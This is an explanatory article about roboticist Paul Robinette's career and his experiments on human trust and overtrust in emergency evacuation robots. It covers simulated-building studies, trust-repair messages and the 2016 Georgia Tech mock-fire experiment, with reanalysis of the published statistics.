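# Paul Robinette: career and research on human trust in robots

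## Who is Paul Robinette, and what posts has he held?

Paul Robinette is a roboticist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell (UMass Lowell), where he is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering and associate chair for master of science programs. In his research on human-robot trust, he studies when people are willing to depend on a robot, what makes them stop, and why they sometimes keep depending on it after it has given them good reason not to. He also works on outdoor robots, in recent years mostly ones that operate on the water.

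His reputation rests largely on an experiment that he and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) published in 2016. They staged a mock fire without warning the volunteers, and every participant in the main study followed an emergency guide robot, a mobile robot that directs people to an exit, including some who had just watched it perform badly. Robinette's earlier experiments in simulated buildings had suggested the opposite. "We absolutely didn't expect this," he said in a press release from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the university's applied research arm.

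### Trust as a belief about risk

Researchers have proposed many definitions of trust. Robinette's papers use one that Alan Wagner, later one of his doctoral advisors, gave in his 2009 Georgia Tech dissertation. Applied to robots, it means that a person trusts a robot when they have accepted some risk by depending on it and believe it will act to reduce that risk.

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, trace their definition of trust to Lee and See, two researchers on automation, who had described trust as an attitude held under uncertainty and vulnerability. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, explain that they changed the terms to risk and belief because they wanted a definition a programmer could put into a robot. Software can estimate risk more easily than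 vulnerability. Belief already has a technical meaning in game theory and artificial intelligence, where it serves as evidence about what another party will probably do.

Their standard illustration is the trust fall, in which one player leans back and a partner is supposed to catch them. Leaning back puts the player at risk and makes the outcome depend on the partner, whereas staying upright avoids that risk whatever the partner does. The player would most like to be caught safely, but would rather not play than hit the floor. The player must also think the partner is likely enough to make the catch.

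An evacuation has the same structure. Robinette, Wagner and Howard assigned illustrative losses to its outcomes in their 2013 symposium paper, *Building and Maintaining Trust Between Humans and Guidance Robots in an Emergency*. An evacuee loses nothing if the robot leads them out safely, 5 units if they ignore the robot and search for the exit alone, and 20 units if they follow the robot and it fails to guide them safely.

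The 2018 paper gives a formula for the risk. If the robot can fail in only one way, the formula reduces to R = L × p, where L is what the person stands to lose and p is the probability of failure. With the evacuation figures, a robot with a one-in-ten chance of failing carries a risk of 20 × 0.1 = 2 units. An evacuee who cared only about average loss should follow any robot whose chance of failure is below one in four, because at one in four the risk equals the 5 units the evacuee would lose by searching alone. Few people in a fire would reason from averages alone, so the formula has each person compare R with θ, a measure of how averse they are to this kind of risk at that moment.

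The team also tested whether ordinary people agreed with its definition of when a situation requires trust. They gave 128 online participants short stories about two characters, Alice and Bob, who faced an investment, a navigation problem or a hiring decision, and asked whether the character's choice indicated trust. When a story met the definition's conditions, 93% of 640 answers agreed with the team that the situation required trust. When a story broke at least one condition, only 66% of 896 answers agreed with the team's "no trust" label, so people saw trust in a fair number of situations that the definition leaves out.

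One easily overlooked requirement for trust is that the person must have an alternative and know it. Someone watching an evacuee follow a robot might call that trust when the evacuee saw no other way to go, and Wagner and colleagues admit that experimenters find this hard to control. This weakens any study that infers trust from behaviour alone, which is one reason Robinette usually asks participants about their trust as well as observing what they do.

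### Overtrust and calibration

People decide based on their own estimates of the loss and its probability, and those estimates can be wrong. Overtrust means relying on a robot because one underestimates the chance that it will fail, the harm if it does, or both. Wagner, Howard and Jason Borenstein gave this definition in a 2018 column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

Robinette had already wondered, in a Georgia Tech press release about the mock fire, whether parents would let a self-driving car take their children to a grandmother's house. Parents who do so accept a risk on the child's behalf and believe that the car will keep it small, so this is trust in Wagner's sense. It becomes overtrust if they send the child because they underestimate the chance of a crash or have not considered what a breakdown would mean for a small child alone in the car. The column discusses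 the same journey. Its authors accept that sending the child could be reasonable if accidents were rare enough, though in 2018 they doubted that they were. Whether the decision is overtrust therefore depends partly on how safe the car is.

Trust calibration means bringing a person's trust in a system into line with what the system can do. The calibrated parents would let the car drive the routes it handles well and refuse the rest. The car could help them, for instance by warning when it approaches a situation it has rarely handled. Calibration can also mean raising trust, since a family that refuses a capable car loses the benefit of using it. Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020) argue in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a survey of ways to model trust mathematically, that designers should calibrate trust rather than try to maximise it.

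Robinette's emphasis changed between 2013 and 2018. The 2013 paper is mostly about winning people's trust, for example by making the robot look like official fire equipment and having it explain its route. It has one short passage on evacuees who trust too much, prompted by a volunteer in an earlier simulation who thought a robot was more trustworthy because it seemed faster. In 2018, he, Wagner and Howard called it "vital" to keep people from trusting a robot too much.

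### Missouri and Georgia Tech

Robinette earned his first three degrees at the Missouri University of Science and Technology, formerly the University of Missouri-Rolla. He received bachelor's degrees in physics and computer engineering in 2008 and a master's in computer engineering in 2010, according to MIT Sea Grant's staff biography, *Paul Robinette*. His master's advisor was Donald Wunsch.

On his web page, *Paul Robinette*, Robinette traces his interest in robots to the university's student robotics team, which he joined in the second semester of his first year and later led as president. The team entered the Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition every year, designing and building a medium-sized robot to cross an outdoor obstacle course without a driver. This was practical engineering without human subjects, and he has continued to do such work alongside psychology throughout his career.

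He then moved to Georgia Tech for a doctorate in robotics, which he completed in December 2015. He names Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner as his advisors. The dated publication list in Howard's 2019 curriculum vitae gives a fair idea of what each contributed to the work.

Robinette first worked with Howard, who had spent twelve years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory before joining Georgia Tech in 2005 and founding the Human-Automation Systems Lab there. She also chaired the university's robotics doctoral program from August 2010 to August 2013, the first years of Robinette's research there. Her lab's work ranged from therapy robots for children to machines that survey ice. Her two earliest listed papers with Robinette, both from August 2011, were on the design of an evacuation robot and on modelling human panic in robot-assisted evacuations. *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, from November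 2012, was their first with "trust" in the title. The Motorola Foundation professorship that Howard held from 2012 to 2015 and an Air Force research grant helped pay for the experiments in the 2017 paper.

Wagner first appears as a co-author in March 2013. He had a bachelor's degree in psychology and a doctorate in computer science, and he worked at GTRI, where he became a senior research scientist. The earlier studies measured trust as the probability that a person would follow a robot to an exit. The 2013 paper instead uses Wagner's definition of trust and his tables of outcomes, which let Robinette ask what the follower believed and had at stake. Robinette, Howard and Wagner all signed the main papers on both the robots and the theory, but the evacuation project was under way before Wagner joined it, and Wagner had worked on the theory of trust before Robinette did.

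Wagner and colleagues count more than 2,168 participants in the collaboration's experiments over four years. Robinette summarizes the results as showing that people tend to overtrust robots in emergency evacuations, a stronger claim than the simulation studies alone would support.

### Aircraft, boats and a faculty post

Robinette's biographies do not fully explain how his time at GTRI overlapped with his doctorate. The 2013 paper lists him under both Georgia Tech's engineering school and GTRI, but his own page dates his work there as a researcher to 2016, after he had graduated. Most likely, he had some attachment to GTRI, Wagner's institute, as a student and took a regular job there afterwards. The author note in the 2017 paper describes him as a GTRI research engineer.

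In that job, Robinette developed autonomy software, which lets a vehicle make its own decisions, for swarms of up to thirty fixed-wing aircraft. MIT Sea Grant also credits him with work on Yellowfin, an underwater robot, and on several ground robots and rotary aircraft.

He went from GTRI to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a research scientist in the Department of Mechanical Engineering. He worked in the Laboratory for Autonomous Marine Sensing Systems and in the autonomous underwater vehicle lab at MIT Sea Grant, the institute's marine research program. His projects covered human-robot teams, the perception of surroundings at sea, and autonomous surface vehicles, which are crewless boats that steer themselves. He began his marine research at MIT and later continued it at Lowell.

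None of his biographies gives the year he joined UMass Lowell, but two papers narrow it down. His November 2018 article with Wagner and Howard lists him at MIT, and his November 2020 survey with Rezaei Khavas and Ahmadzadeh lists him in Lowell's Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering. The earlier limit is slightly uncertain, because a journal article can list an affiliation that its author has since left.

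Robinette started at Lowell as an assistant professor, the usual entry rank for American faculty without tenure (a permanent appointment). Hartman (2025) announced Robinette's promotion to associate professor with tenure in a university notice of 12 June 2025, effective 1 September 2025.

His current titles appear at the top of his staff profile, UMass Lowell's *Paul Robinette, Ph.D*, and on the robotics program's staff list, UMass Lowell's *Faculty*. His rank before the promotion, assistant professor, still appears in the opening sentence of the staff profile, on his own page, and in AI-CARING's *Paul Robinette*, a biography from a research program on smart assistants in which he works on trust calibration. The staff profile lists his expertise as human-robot interaction and trust, robot ethics, and field and marine robotics.

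## What did his doctoral experiments in simulated buildings show?

Robinette's doctoral work began with the problem of evacuating buildings that most occupants do not know well, such as shopping malls. An exit sign points the same way even when the route behind it is on fire, and firefighters may need several minutes to arrive. Robinette and Howard (2011), in *Emergency Evacuation Robot Design*, proposed keeping robots inside malls, convention centres and other large buildings. The robots would start up with the fire alarm and lead people to the best exit, with a human operator overseeing the group.

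Every robot would begin as a "rescuer", searching for people. When it met a group, it would become a "leader" and guide them out. A robot that found an injured person could stay as an "aider" and connect the victim to emergency crews. A "notifier" would stand in an open area as an exit sign or block an unsafe door. Robinette and Howard drew two possible designs. One was a three-sided column as tall as an adult, with lit exit signs and red stripes meant to recall a fire truck, and the other was a white cylinder with a large arrow on top.

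In *Incorporating a Model of Human Panic Behavior for Robotic-Based Emergency Evacuation*, Robinette and Howard simulated a crowd to estimate how much such robots might help. About a hundred people, in twenty groups, started at random places in a square space with an exit at each corner. Each followed a ranked list of rules. Members of close-knit groups first looked for one another, as an earlier researcher had found among survivors of a 1973 fire at a leisure centre. After that, people headed for an exit if they could see one, otherwise for a robot, otherwise for other people. Anyone who could see none of these wandered at random.

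Significantly more simulated people escaped when four robots were present. Robinette and Howard said this was unsurprising, since a simulated person who could see neither a robot nor a sign had little chance of getting out. The simulation's rules also made everyone follow a robot as soon as they saw one. The simulation therefore showed what robots could do for people who already trusted them, but it did not test whether real people would trust them.

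### Fifteen volunteers in a virtual mall

For *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots* (2012), Robinette and Howard had 15 volunteers steer through a simulated three-dimensional mall on their own computers. When a volunteer reached the back of the mall, smoke filled the view and a message ordered them to evacuate. Each volunteer completed seven runs in random order, one without a robot and six in which one of two robot designs pointed to one of three exits. Every volunteer followed the robot at least twice, and five followed it all six times.

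These numbers are weak evidence of how the public would behave, because all the volunteers were male students aged 20 to 32, they lost nothing by being slow, and after a few runs they knew the mall. Six said they had followed the robots only until they understood the layout. The volunteers' complaints were more useful. Four stopped trusting the robot when it led them past a clearly marked exit to a more distant one, a detour the experimenters had planned. The two designs earned almost identical ratings, although one volunteer compared the striped robot to a candy cane and another thought the cylinder looked like a trash can.

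### Scoring a decision to trust

The volunteers' complaints helped prompt the team to ask why a particular evacuee might refuse to follow a robot. In 2013 Robinette and colleagues answered by adjusting their outcome matrix, a table of the losces they had assigned to an evacuation's outcomes. For a parent whose child is missing, following even a perfect robot carries a heavy loss, because it means leaving the child behind. Reassuring the parent about the robot would not reduce that loss, so the robot would do better to help look for the child or find out whether the child was already outside.

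Robinette, Wagner and Howard, in *Modeling Human-Robot Trust in Emergencies*, a two-page paper from 2014, turned this into a proposal for predicting the decision. They gave the evacuee three matrices. One represents the danger of the situation, such as smoke or alarms. Another represents the risk suggested by the robot's appearance, and the last represents the risk suggested by its behaviour, such as bumping into an obstacle. The robot would combine them in a weighted sum:

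M = w₁ × situation + w₂ × appearance + w₃ × behaviour

The weights w represent how much each matrix matters to that person. In an invented example, the situation favours following by 4 points and the robot's official markings favour it by 1, but the evacuee has just seen the robot hit a wall, which counts 6 points against. With equal weights of 1, the total is −1 and the evacuee goes alone. If the situation has a weight of 2 instead, the total is +3 and the evacuee follows. The prediction therefore depends on the weights. In 2014 the team had no values for them and planned to estimate them by showing people short videos online and asking what they would do.

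Robinette and colleagues did make one prediction in the proposal without using any weights. They expected that people would generally be more likely to follow the robot when their surroundings were more dangerous.

### Two rounds in a maze

The larger experiments focused on the robot's behaviour. Robinette and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had them find their way out of a virtual office building laid out as a maze. The team first submitted the paper in March 2015, before the mock fire became public, and it appeared in 2017.

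Each participant practised moving around, saw examples of how earlier players had supposedly fared, and chose whether to use a robot guide. They then went through a maze and answered questions about their choice. In a second round, they chose again for a new maze. The robot performed the same way in both rounds, but the participants did not know that it would.

The robot behaved in one of three ways. An efficient robot went straight to the exit and could reach it within 30 seconds. A circuitous robot explored many wrong routes and needed about 90 seconds. An incorrect robot went without hesitation to a corner with no exit and stopped there. The team had tried other failures in pilot tests, including robots that drove in loops or searched everywhere except the right place, but dropped them because people took too long to notice that anything was wrong. Some followed the endlessly searching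 robot for more than 15 minutes.

The researchers measured trust by whether people chose the robot again and whether they agreed that they had trusted it when they decided. Participants could also answer that trust had played no part in the decision, because in pilot tests some had taken "disagree" to mean active distrust. Only agreement counted as self-reported trust.

In the first experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus in each round by leaving within 30 seconds. After that the bonus shrank, reaching zero at 90 seconds. In the second, 129 people saw an emergency warning and a 60-second countdown, and anyone still inside when it ended "died" in the simulation. The examples in both experiments implied that following a good robot would normally lead to the full bonus or survival, following a bad one would normally lead to neither, and going alone would bring about half the bonus or a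 50% chance of surviving.

Before they knew anything about the robot, 85% of people in the money experiment chose to use it, compared with 70% in the survival experiment. This fits poorly with the 2014 prediction that danger encourages following. Many participants explained that they did not want to trust a machine with their lives. Greater danger made a good guide more valuable but a bad one more harmful, and the second effect evidently mattered more to some people. Wagner and colleagues later acknowledged that the team's experiments partly supported and partly conflicted with their framework for trust.

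The second-round results cover only people who had used the robot in the first round, 30 for each behaviour in each experiment. When the robot's first-round guidance had been circuitous or incorrect, self-reported trust fell by 53 percentage points in both experiments. Use of the robot fell by 30 points when money was at stake and by 50 points when survival was at stake. When the guidance had been efficient, use fell by 17 points with money at stake and by 3 points with survival at stake.

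It made no significant difference whether the robot wandered or stopped in the wrong place. Robinette and colleagues concluded that people cared only that the robot had failed. A simpler explanation for the survival experiment is that both failures normally ended in the same simulated death, because the wandering robot needed about 90 seconds and the round lasted 60.

### Why the team came to doubt money

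Economists and psychologists often study trust by letting people bet small sums of money on a partner, and the first maze experiment used this method. Of the 60 people who had seen the robot fail, 42 chose it again, though 20 of those 42 did not say they trusted it. When asked what mattered most to them, 55 participants named money, 25 named time and 24 named fun. Some people who went back to the robot wrote that they were curious, while others thought it would improve or was still better than no help.

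If people will give up a bonus to see what a robot does next, then using the robot is a poor sign that they trust it. Robinette and colleagues concluded that money may be a flawed stand-in for danger in research on high-risk trust. In the survival experiment people's choices matched their stated trust more closely. The second-round answers in the paper's table of comments break down as follows:

| Second round, survival experiment | Reported trust | Did not report trust |
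|---|---|---|
| Used the robot | 48 | 12 |
| Did not use the robot | 1 | 29 |

The phi coefficient, written φ, measures how closely two yes-or-no answers go together. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. To calculate it, multiply the two cells where the answers agree, subtract the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

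φ = (48 × 29 − 12 × 1) / √(60 × 30 × 49 × 41) = 1,380 / 1,902 ≈ 0.73

The published figure is 0.745. The small gap is probably due to one participant counted in the wrong category. An earlier technical report on the same experiments, Robinette, Wagner and Howard's *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2015), states that 47% and 53% of participants reused the circuitous and incorrect robots, respectively. That is 30 of 60 people, but the table has 31. Moving one person from "used but did not report trust" to "neither" gives exactly 0.745. The same calculation for the money experiment gives 0.42, as published.

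The case against money is weaker than these two correlations suggest, because the experiments differed in more than the stake. The survival version used a robot with waving arms and emergency signs, described the maze as a building, and stopped people after 60 seconds. In the money version, 42 of 60 people reused a failed robot, compared with 30 of 60 in the survival version. This difference is probably not due to chance (p ≈ 0.03), but it can't be attributed to the stake alone. The stake was also only a dollar, and a larger sum might have made people think harder.

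Curiosity also remained a motive under simulated danger, though few people in a burning building would follow a bad guide to see where it went. In the table of comments, curiosity accounts for 15 of the 42 people who went back to a failed robot in the money experiment and 13 of the 31 in the survival experiment.

### Can a robot win back trust?

If a robot loses half its followers after one mistake, it needs a way to recover. In a 2015 paper, *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested apologies, promises and a piece of information as ways to repair trust. A robot led each online participant to a meeting room in a virtual office, either directly or by a detour through and around another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and the participant had 30 seconds to get out. The robot waited to lead them to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to a marked exit about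 equally far away.

The detour made people less likely to follow the robot, as intended: 71% followed a robot that had been efficient, while 24% followed one that had been circuitous. However, 21 of the 58 people in the circuitous control group said the robot had guided them well, so over a third had not seen the detour as much of a fault.

In the remaining conditions, the robot took the detour and then showed a speech bubble. Some participants saw an apology or promise as soon as they reached the meeting room, and others saw one during the emergency, when they had to choose an exit. One group was told during the emergency that the robot's exit was closer. Another saw an empty bubble, as a test of whether a message merely drew attention to the robot.

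The percentages for these conditions are calculated from the published group sizes and p-values, assuming ordinary chi-squared tests. The resulting counts of followers add up to the 170 that the paper reports.

| Condition | People analysed | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient robot, no message | 56 | 71% |
| Circuitous robot, no message | 58 | 24% |
| Empty bubble in the emergency | 38 | about 39% |
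| Promise straight after the detour | 25 | about 40% |
| Apology straight after the detour | 34 | about 41% |
| Promise in the emergency | 33 | about 79% |
| Apology in the emergency | 34 | about 62% |
| "This exit is closer" in the emergency | 41 | about 73% |

All the messages that used words and appeared during the emergency beat the circuitous control at p < 0.001. The early promise (p = 0.144) and early apology (p = 0.086) did not beat it significantly. Robinette and colleagues therefore advised that a robot should wait to apologize until someone next has to decide whether to trust it. They suggested that people give little weight to a promise about "next time" because there may never be one, whereas a promise about "this time" concerns a decision they already face.

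That advice rests on a comparison between early and late messages, for which the evidence is uneven. The early and late promises differed significantly (p = 0.003), but the early and late apologies did not (p = 0.089). Only the late apology beat the control, but this doesn't show that apologies work better late, because the difference between the two apologies could be due to chance. The promise result is also uncertain because the wording changed along with the timing, from "next time" in the early version to "this time" in the late one.

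Of 450 otherwise valid participants, 29% were excluded for failing a check on whether they remembered the robot's message, leaving 319 for analysis. The two control groups had no message to remember, so the exclusions presumably all came from the other six groups, which would have lost about 39% of their participants. Those groups would then include only attentive people, while the control groups include everyone. The group shown an empty bubble is a fairer baseline because it probably faced the same check. Compared with that group, the late promise and the claim about the closer exit still did clearly better, but the late apology fell just short of significance, at about p = 0.06.

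*When Should a Robot Apologize?* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) strengthens the general claim about timing. Nayyar and Wagner reran the simulation with new participants and found that 23% followed the robot after an early message and 70% after a late one (p < 0.001). When the late message vanished after three seconds, the figure fell to 53%, which suggests that people needed time to take it in. When they removed the emergency and just asked people to leave the building, 42% followed after an early message and 50% after a late one, which was not a significant difference. However, their results do not separate apologies from promises, and 234 of their 558 participants failed the memory check.

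The claim that the robot's exit was closer was not really true, since the two exits were about the same distance away. Participants did not check it, and this short, plausible sentence persuaded most of them to trust the robot again, even though it had just guided them badly. The result is encouraging for designers trying to restore trust, but it also raises concern about overtrust.

### What an online fire leaves out

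The simulations let the team reach hundreds of people with more varied backgrounds than the usual student volunteers and repeat the same failure exactly. Many participants took the task seriously. Some in the survival maze were upset when they failed to escape, and nearly all of those vowed to survive the next round.

Still, the participants were probably sitting safely at home. Robinette and colleagues acknowledged that pretending to be in an emergency was unlikely to produce the adrenaline of a real one, and that people might decide differently in a fire.

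How much trust a mistake destroyed also depended on the building. In the survival maze, half the people who had seen the robot fail went back to it, but in the office only 24% followed the circuitous robot when it offered no message. The maze had no signs to follow, and people had been told that they had about an even chance of surviving if they went alone. The office had a marked exit close by, and across all conditions 126 of the 149 people who refused the robot went straight to that exit. Some of the people who kept using a bad robot in the maze may have done so because they had no attractive alternative.

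Most people in the office simulation stopped following a silent robot after it made one obvious mistake, whereas most people in the mock fire kept following the robot despite its mistake. Robinette and colleagues could not say which setting better reflected how people would treat a robot in a real emergency.

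## What happened in the 2016 mock fire, and what does it prove?

The mock fire was an attempt to repeat the office simulation in a real building. Robinette, Howard and Wagner, with the graduate researchers Wenchen Li and Robert Allen, had a physical robot guide people to a meeting room, sometimes badly. They then staged an emergency to see whether the same people would follow it. The simulations suggested that those who had watched it get lost would refuse. The team's formula for risk suggested the same, since a robot that has just made a mistake should seem more likely to fail.

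### From the front door to the smoke

The volunteers came from Georgia Tech, most of them students, and each received $10. They were told that they would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article and take a comprehension test, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016). The researchers also said they were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room, and did not mention an emergency.

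In a WUSF radio interview, *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?*, Robinette said the robot had a red base with four wheels, a sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" and two arms holding lighted wands. The arms reflected the team's earlier design studies. According to Wagner's slide presentation *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, people in those studies could not tell where to go from a robot's movement alone, but they easily understood a robot with several arms.

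A hidden researcher drove the robot by remote control, so the team could decide which mistakes each volunteer saw. The robot led thirteen people straight to the conference room. For the other thirteen, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

Each volunteer then sat in the conference room with the door closed, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off the smoke alarm. Volunteers who opened the door found the robot in the smoke. Its sign, dark until then, was lit, and its arms pointed towards the back of the building. There was a back door in that direction, but the volunteers had never seen it and, unlike the door they had come in by, it had no exit sign.

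All 26 followed the robot, as Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*.

### The other sixteen volunteers

In the radio interview, Robinette said that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two stood beside it without heading for either exit, and three went to the front door and asked the experimenter there what was going on. Many accounts of the experiment imply that all 42 followed. The confusion probably began with Georgia Tech's press release, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), which gives the total of 42 and then quotes Robinette as saying that "all of the volunteers" followed. That is true only of the 26 in the main study.

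The other 16 people took part in three small variants that the team added to find out what would make someone refuse. Wagner's slides list them as "broken robot", "immobilized robot" (five people) and "incorrect guidance" (six people), which leaves five for the broken robot. Several volunteers saw the robot stop on the way to the conference room and heard an experimenter say that it had broken down. In the incorrect-guidance variant, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, with no visible exit, during the emergency.

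Subtracting the main study from Robinette's count shows that 11 people in the variants followed the robot, two stood still and three left by the front door. The researchers wrote that they could deter people from following the robot only by having it make errors during the emergency. The announcement that the robot had broken down therefore seems to have deterred nobody.

The dark room is the most alarming part of the experiment and the easiest to overstate. Robinette, Li and colleagues report that most of the six people in that variant did not leave safely the way they had come in. That means at least four people, but two of them could have been the pair who stood still, so as few as two may have headed for the dark room.

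### How much can 26 people prove?

If a fraction r of people like these volunteers would refuse to follow the robot, the chance that 26 in a row all follow is (1 − r)²⁶, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.11. The result is therefore compatible, at one-sided 95% confidence, with up to about 11% of people refusing. By the same calculation, the result for the 13 who had seen the robot get lost is compatible with up to about 21% refusing.

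The sample is large enough, however, to show that people behaved differently from those in the simulation. Only 24% of people in the virtual office followed a robot that had taken a detour and then offered no message. At that rate, the chance of all 13 people in the real building following the robot would have been about one in a hundred million. Even at the 71% rate for a good robot online, all 13 would have followed only about 1% of the time.

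The experiment is much weaker evidence that the robot's mistakes made no difference. Everyone in both groups followed the robot, so the team could not tell whether the detour had made people warier, but not enough to walk the other way.

### Why did they follow?

Georgia Tech reported the team's first explanation, that the robot may have become an "authority figure" that people were more inclined to trust under time pressure. In *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, Bruce Schneier (2016), a writer on computer security, wondered where the robot would rank among other possible guides, such as someone in protective gear, a businesswoman or a student who was visibly panicking. The experiment had no human guide, so it cannot show how the robot would compare.

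A second explanation is that participants believed the robot's sign. The Christian Science Monitor quotes the researchers, who worried that participants seemed "willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" even after it had failed at a related task. Wagner said more broadly in the press release that people seem to think robots know more about the world than they really do and never make mistakes.

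The volunteers' answers complicate both explanations. Wagner and colleagues report that most of those who saw the early mistake recognized it as a mistake. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment. Others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Many had not noticed the exit sign and had concentrated almost entirely on the robot.

This last finding is a problem for a study of trust, because under Wagner's definition someone who sees only one way out is not trusting the robot. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that stress may have narrowed people's attention to the most obvious route, the one the robot was pointing to, and that it is "open to debate" whether trust played any part in the decision.

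The survey answers did not settle whether people trusted the robot either. 81% indicated that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that they inferred this afterwards from having just followed it.

In 2017 Robinette, Howard and Wagner wrote that people can overtrust a robot by misjudging either its abilities or intentions, or how risky the situation is. A participant who thought the robot was a better guide than the exit sign would have misjudged its abilities. If someone smelled smoke and felt safe, they might have misjudged the risk, or they might have guessed correctly that there was no fire.

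### Was following the robot a mistake?

That possibility is the main difficulty in interpreting the experiment. A volunteer who thinks the fire is staged risks nothing by following the robot, and might do so to be polite or to finish the task. The researchers raised these explanations themselves, and also suggested that young university students may be unusually trusting of technology. According to Wagner's slides, volunteers gave the emergency low scores for realism, although their answers on a confusion scale changed noticeably.

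The team replies that people followed the robot whether or not they said the emergency had seemed realistic, and that ethics rules prevent researchers from putting anyone in real danger. The point about ethics is plainly right, but we would also expect people to follow the robot regardless of whether they believed in the fire if everyone was simply cooperating with an experiment.

Readers of Schneier's blog raised other objections. One argued that leading visitors to a conference room was not the main job of a robot labelled as an emergency guide, so failing at it revealed little about how the robot would perform in a fire. Another replied that both jobs involve taking people from one place to another. The robot's appearance somewhat supports the first reader's argument, because its sign lit up only when the emergency began, which could suggest that emergency guidance was its main job. The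 first reader also proposed a better test, in which the robot would mislead people in one emergency and then offer to guide them in a second.

Another reader pointed out that the researchers had filled the hallway people came in by with smoke, and most people learn early not to walk into smoke if there is another way out. A robot can also have newer information than a wall sign. But evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in through, even when another exit is closer. The robot's directions, the smoke, or both overcame that habit in all 26 people.

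Following the circuitous robot was not clearly a mistake either. It had wasted time, but it did reach the conference room. Under the losses the team had assigned to an evacuation in 2013, following makes sense as long as the robot's chance of failure is below one in four. A person could reasonably have estimated the chance to be that low after one slow but successful trip. In the main study, the robot also pointed to a real exit. Showing that these people overtrusted it would require comparing how likely they thought it was to fail with how often it would have failed.

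The case for overtrust is much stronger for anyone who headed towards a dark, blocked room, but very few people can have done so. The main study supports a narrower conclusion that is useful for designers, that people may still follow a robot when an alarm sounds even if it has recently failed at guiding them. It does not show how much of the effect was due to the robot, because the team did not compare it with something like a lit arrow on a stand, which might have drawn just as many people to the back door.

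### Why the simulations suggested the opposite

The exit sign may explain much of the difference. It was easy to see on a computer screen, and most people who did not follow the robot in the virtual office went straight to the marked exit. In the smoky hallway, few people noticed the sign.

Being in the same room as a robot also seems to matter. Wagner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot beside them told them to, but not when it told them over a video link. Ignoring a robot that is waving its arms a few feet away may feel ruder than ignoring a figure on a screen at home, particularly when the robot's owners are somewhere in the building.

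Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, suggest that danger may have raised people's trust. Frightened people may be glad to hand responsibility to a robot, which they can then blame if things go badly. This fits the idea of the robot as an authority, but it is hard to reconcile with the maze experiments, in which fewer people chose the robot when survival was at stake than when money was. It also requires volunteers to have felt endangered by a fire that they rated as unrealistic. That remains possible, because an alarm can startle even people who doubt it.

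The volunteers also differed. Participants in the virtual office were about 32 years old on average, while most of those in the mock fire were students. Moving from the screen to the building changed the participants, the surroundings and the robot's physical presence at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### What Robinette said in public

Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor that he had expected some people to trust the robot, but not "100 percent" of them. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) repeats his remark to New Scientist that the team had originally expected people to trust the robot too little and thought it would have to prove that the robot deserved more trust.

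On the radio, he compared the result to how people still tend to follow their GPS, although everyone has a story about being led the wrong way. The comparison suits the main study, because a GPS that has made one mistake is usually still worth following. He also thought that people might learn to ignore evacuation robots, as they ignore fire alarms after too many false ones, but that a machine that comes up and tells them to leave would be harder to ignore.

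Robinette concluded that people will generally believe a robot that claims it can do something, so it must be designed to tell them when it is not working properly or is doing a different task than they think. When the interviewer, Robert Siegel, suggested that this meant programming some humility into the robot, Robinette agreed.

In the press release he also asked whether people would trust a robot to make their hamburgers, leave a baby with a machine because its sign read "child-care robot", or trust a driverless car with their children. He left these questions open, saying, "We don't know why people trust or don't trust machines."

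His advisors were more willing to treat excessive trust as the problem to solve. Wagner said the more important question might now be how to prevent people from trusting rescue robots too much. Howard said robots placed in situations that evoke trust should be designed to reduce that trust when it could harm people.

### Later tests

The closest later test also came from Wagner's group. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment, and a robot offered to lead participants to a distant, less familiar exit. They tested 112 people, some alone and some in groups, and report that 95.28% followed the robot. No whole number of people out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 out of 106 does, so the calculation probably left out a few participants.

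This is good evidence that people will follow a robot away from a familiar route, from a sample about four times the size of the original. The refusal rate of roughly 5% is consistent with the 2016 result, which was compatible with rates up to 11%. But the main conditions varied the number of people and the type of robot guidance, not whether the robot had failed beforehand. The study therefore gives stronger support to the 2016 finding that people follow a robot than to the finding that they do so even when they have just seen it fail.

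At least one other physical test produced a much lower figure. Wagner's 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes an experiment published by Boukas and colleagues in 2015, in which a robot improved evacuation times in a simulated evacuation but influenced only about 12% of the evacuees to follow it. Wagner knew of no other evacuation experiment outside his own team's research that had tested a physical robot with human participants. Most of the evidence for near-universal following therefore comes from one group of collaborators.

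In 2017, Booth and colleagues studied trust in robots outside emergencies. Their robot waited at the locked doors of a student dormitory and asked people to let it in. Wagner and colleagues report that groups did so about 70% of the time, and that individuals did so about 80% of the time when the robot posed as a food-delivery machine. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway, which suggests that people sometimes defer to a robot without believing that it is safe.

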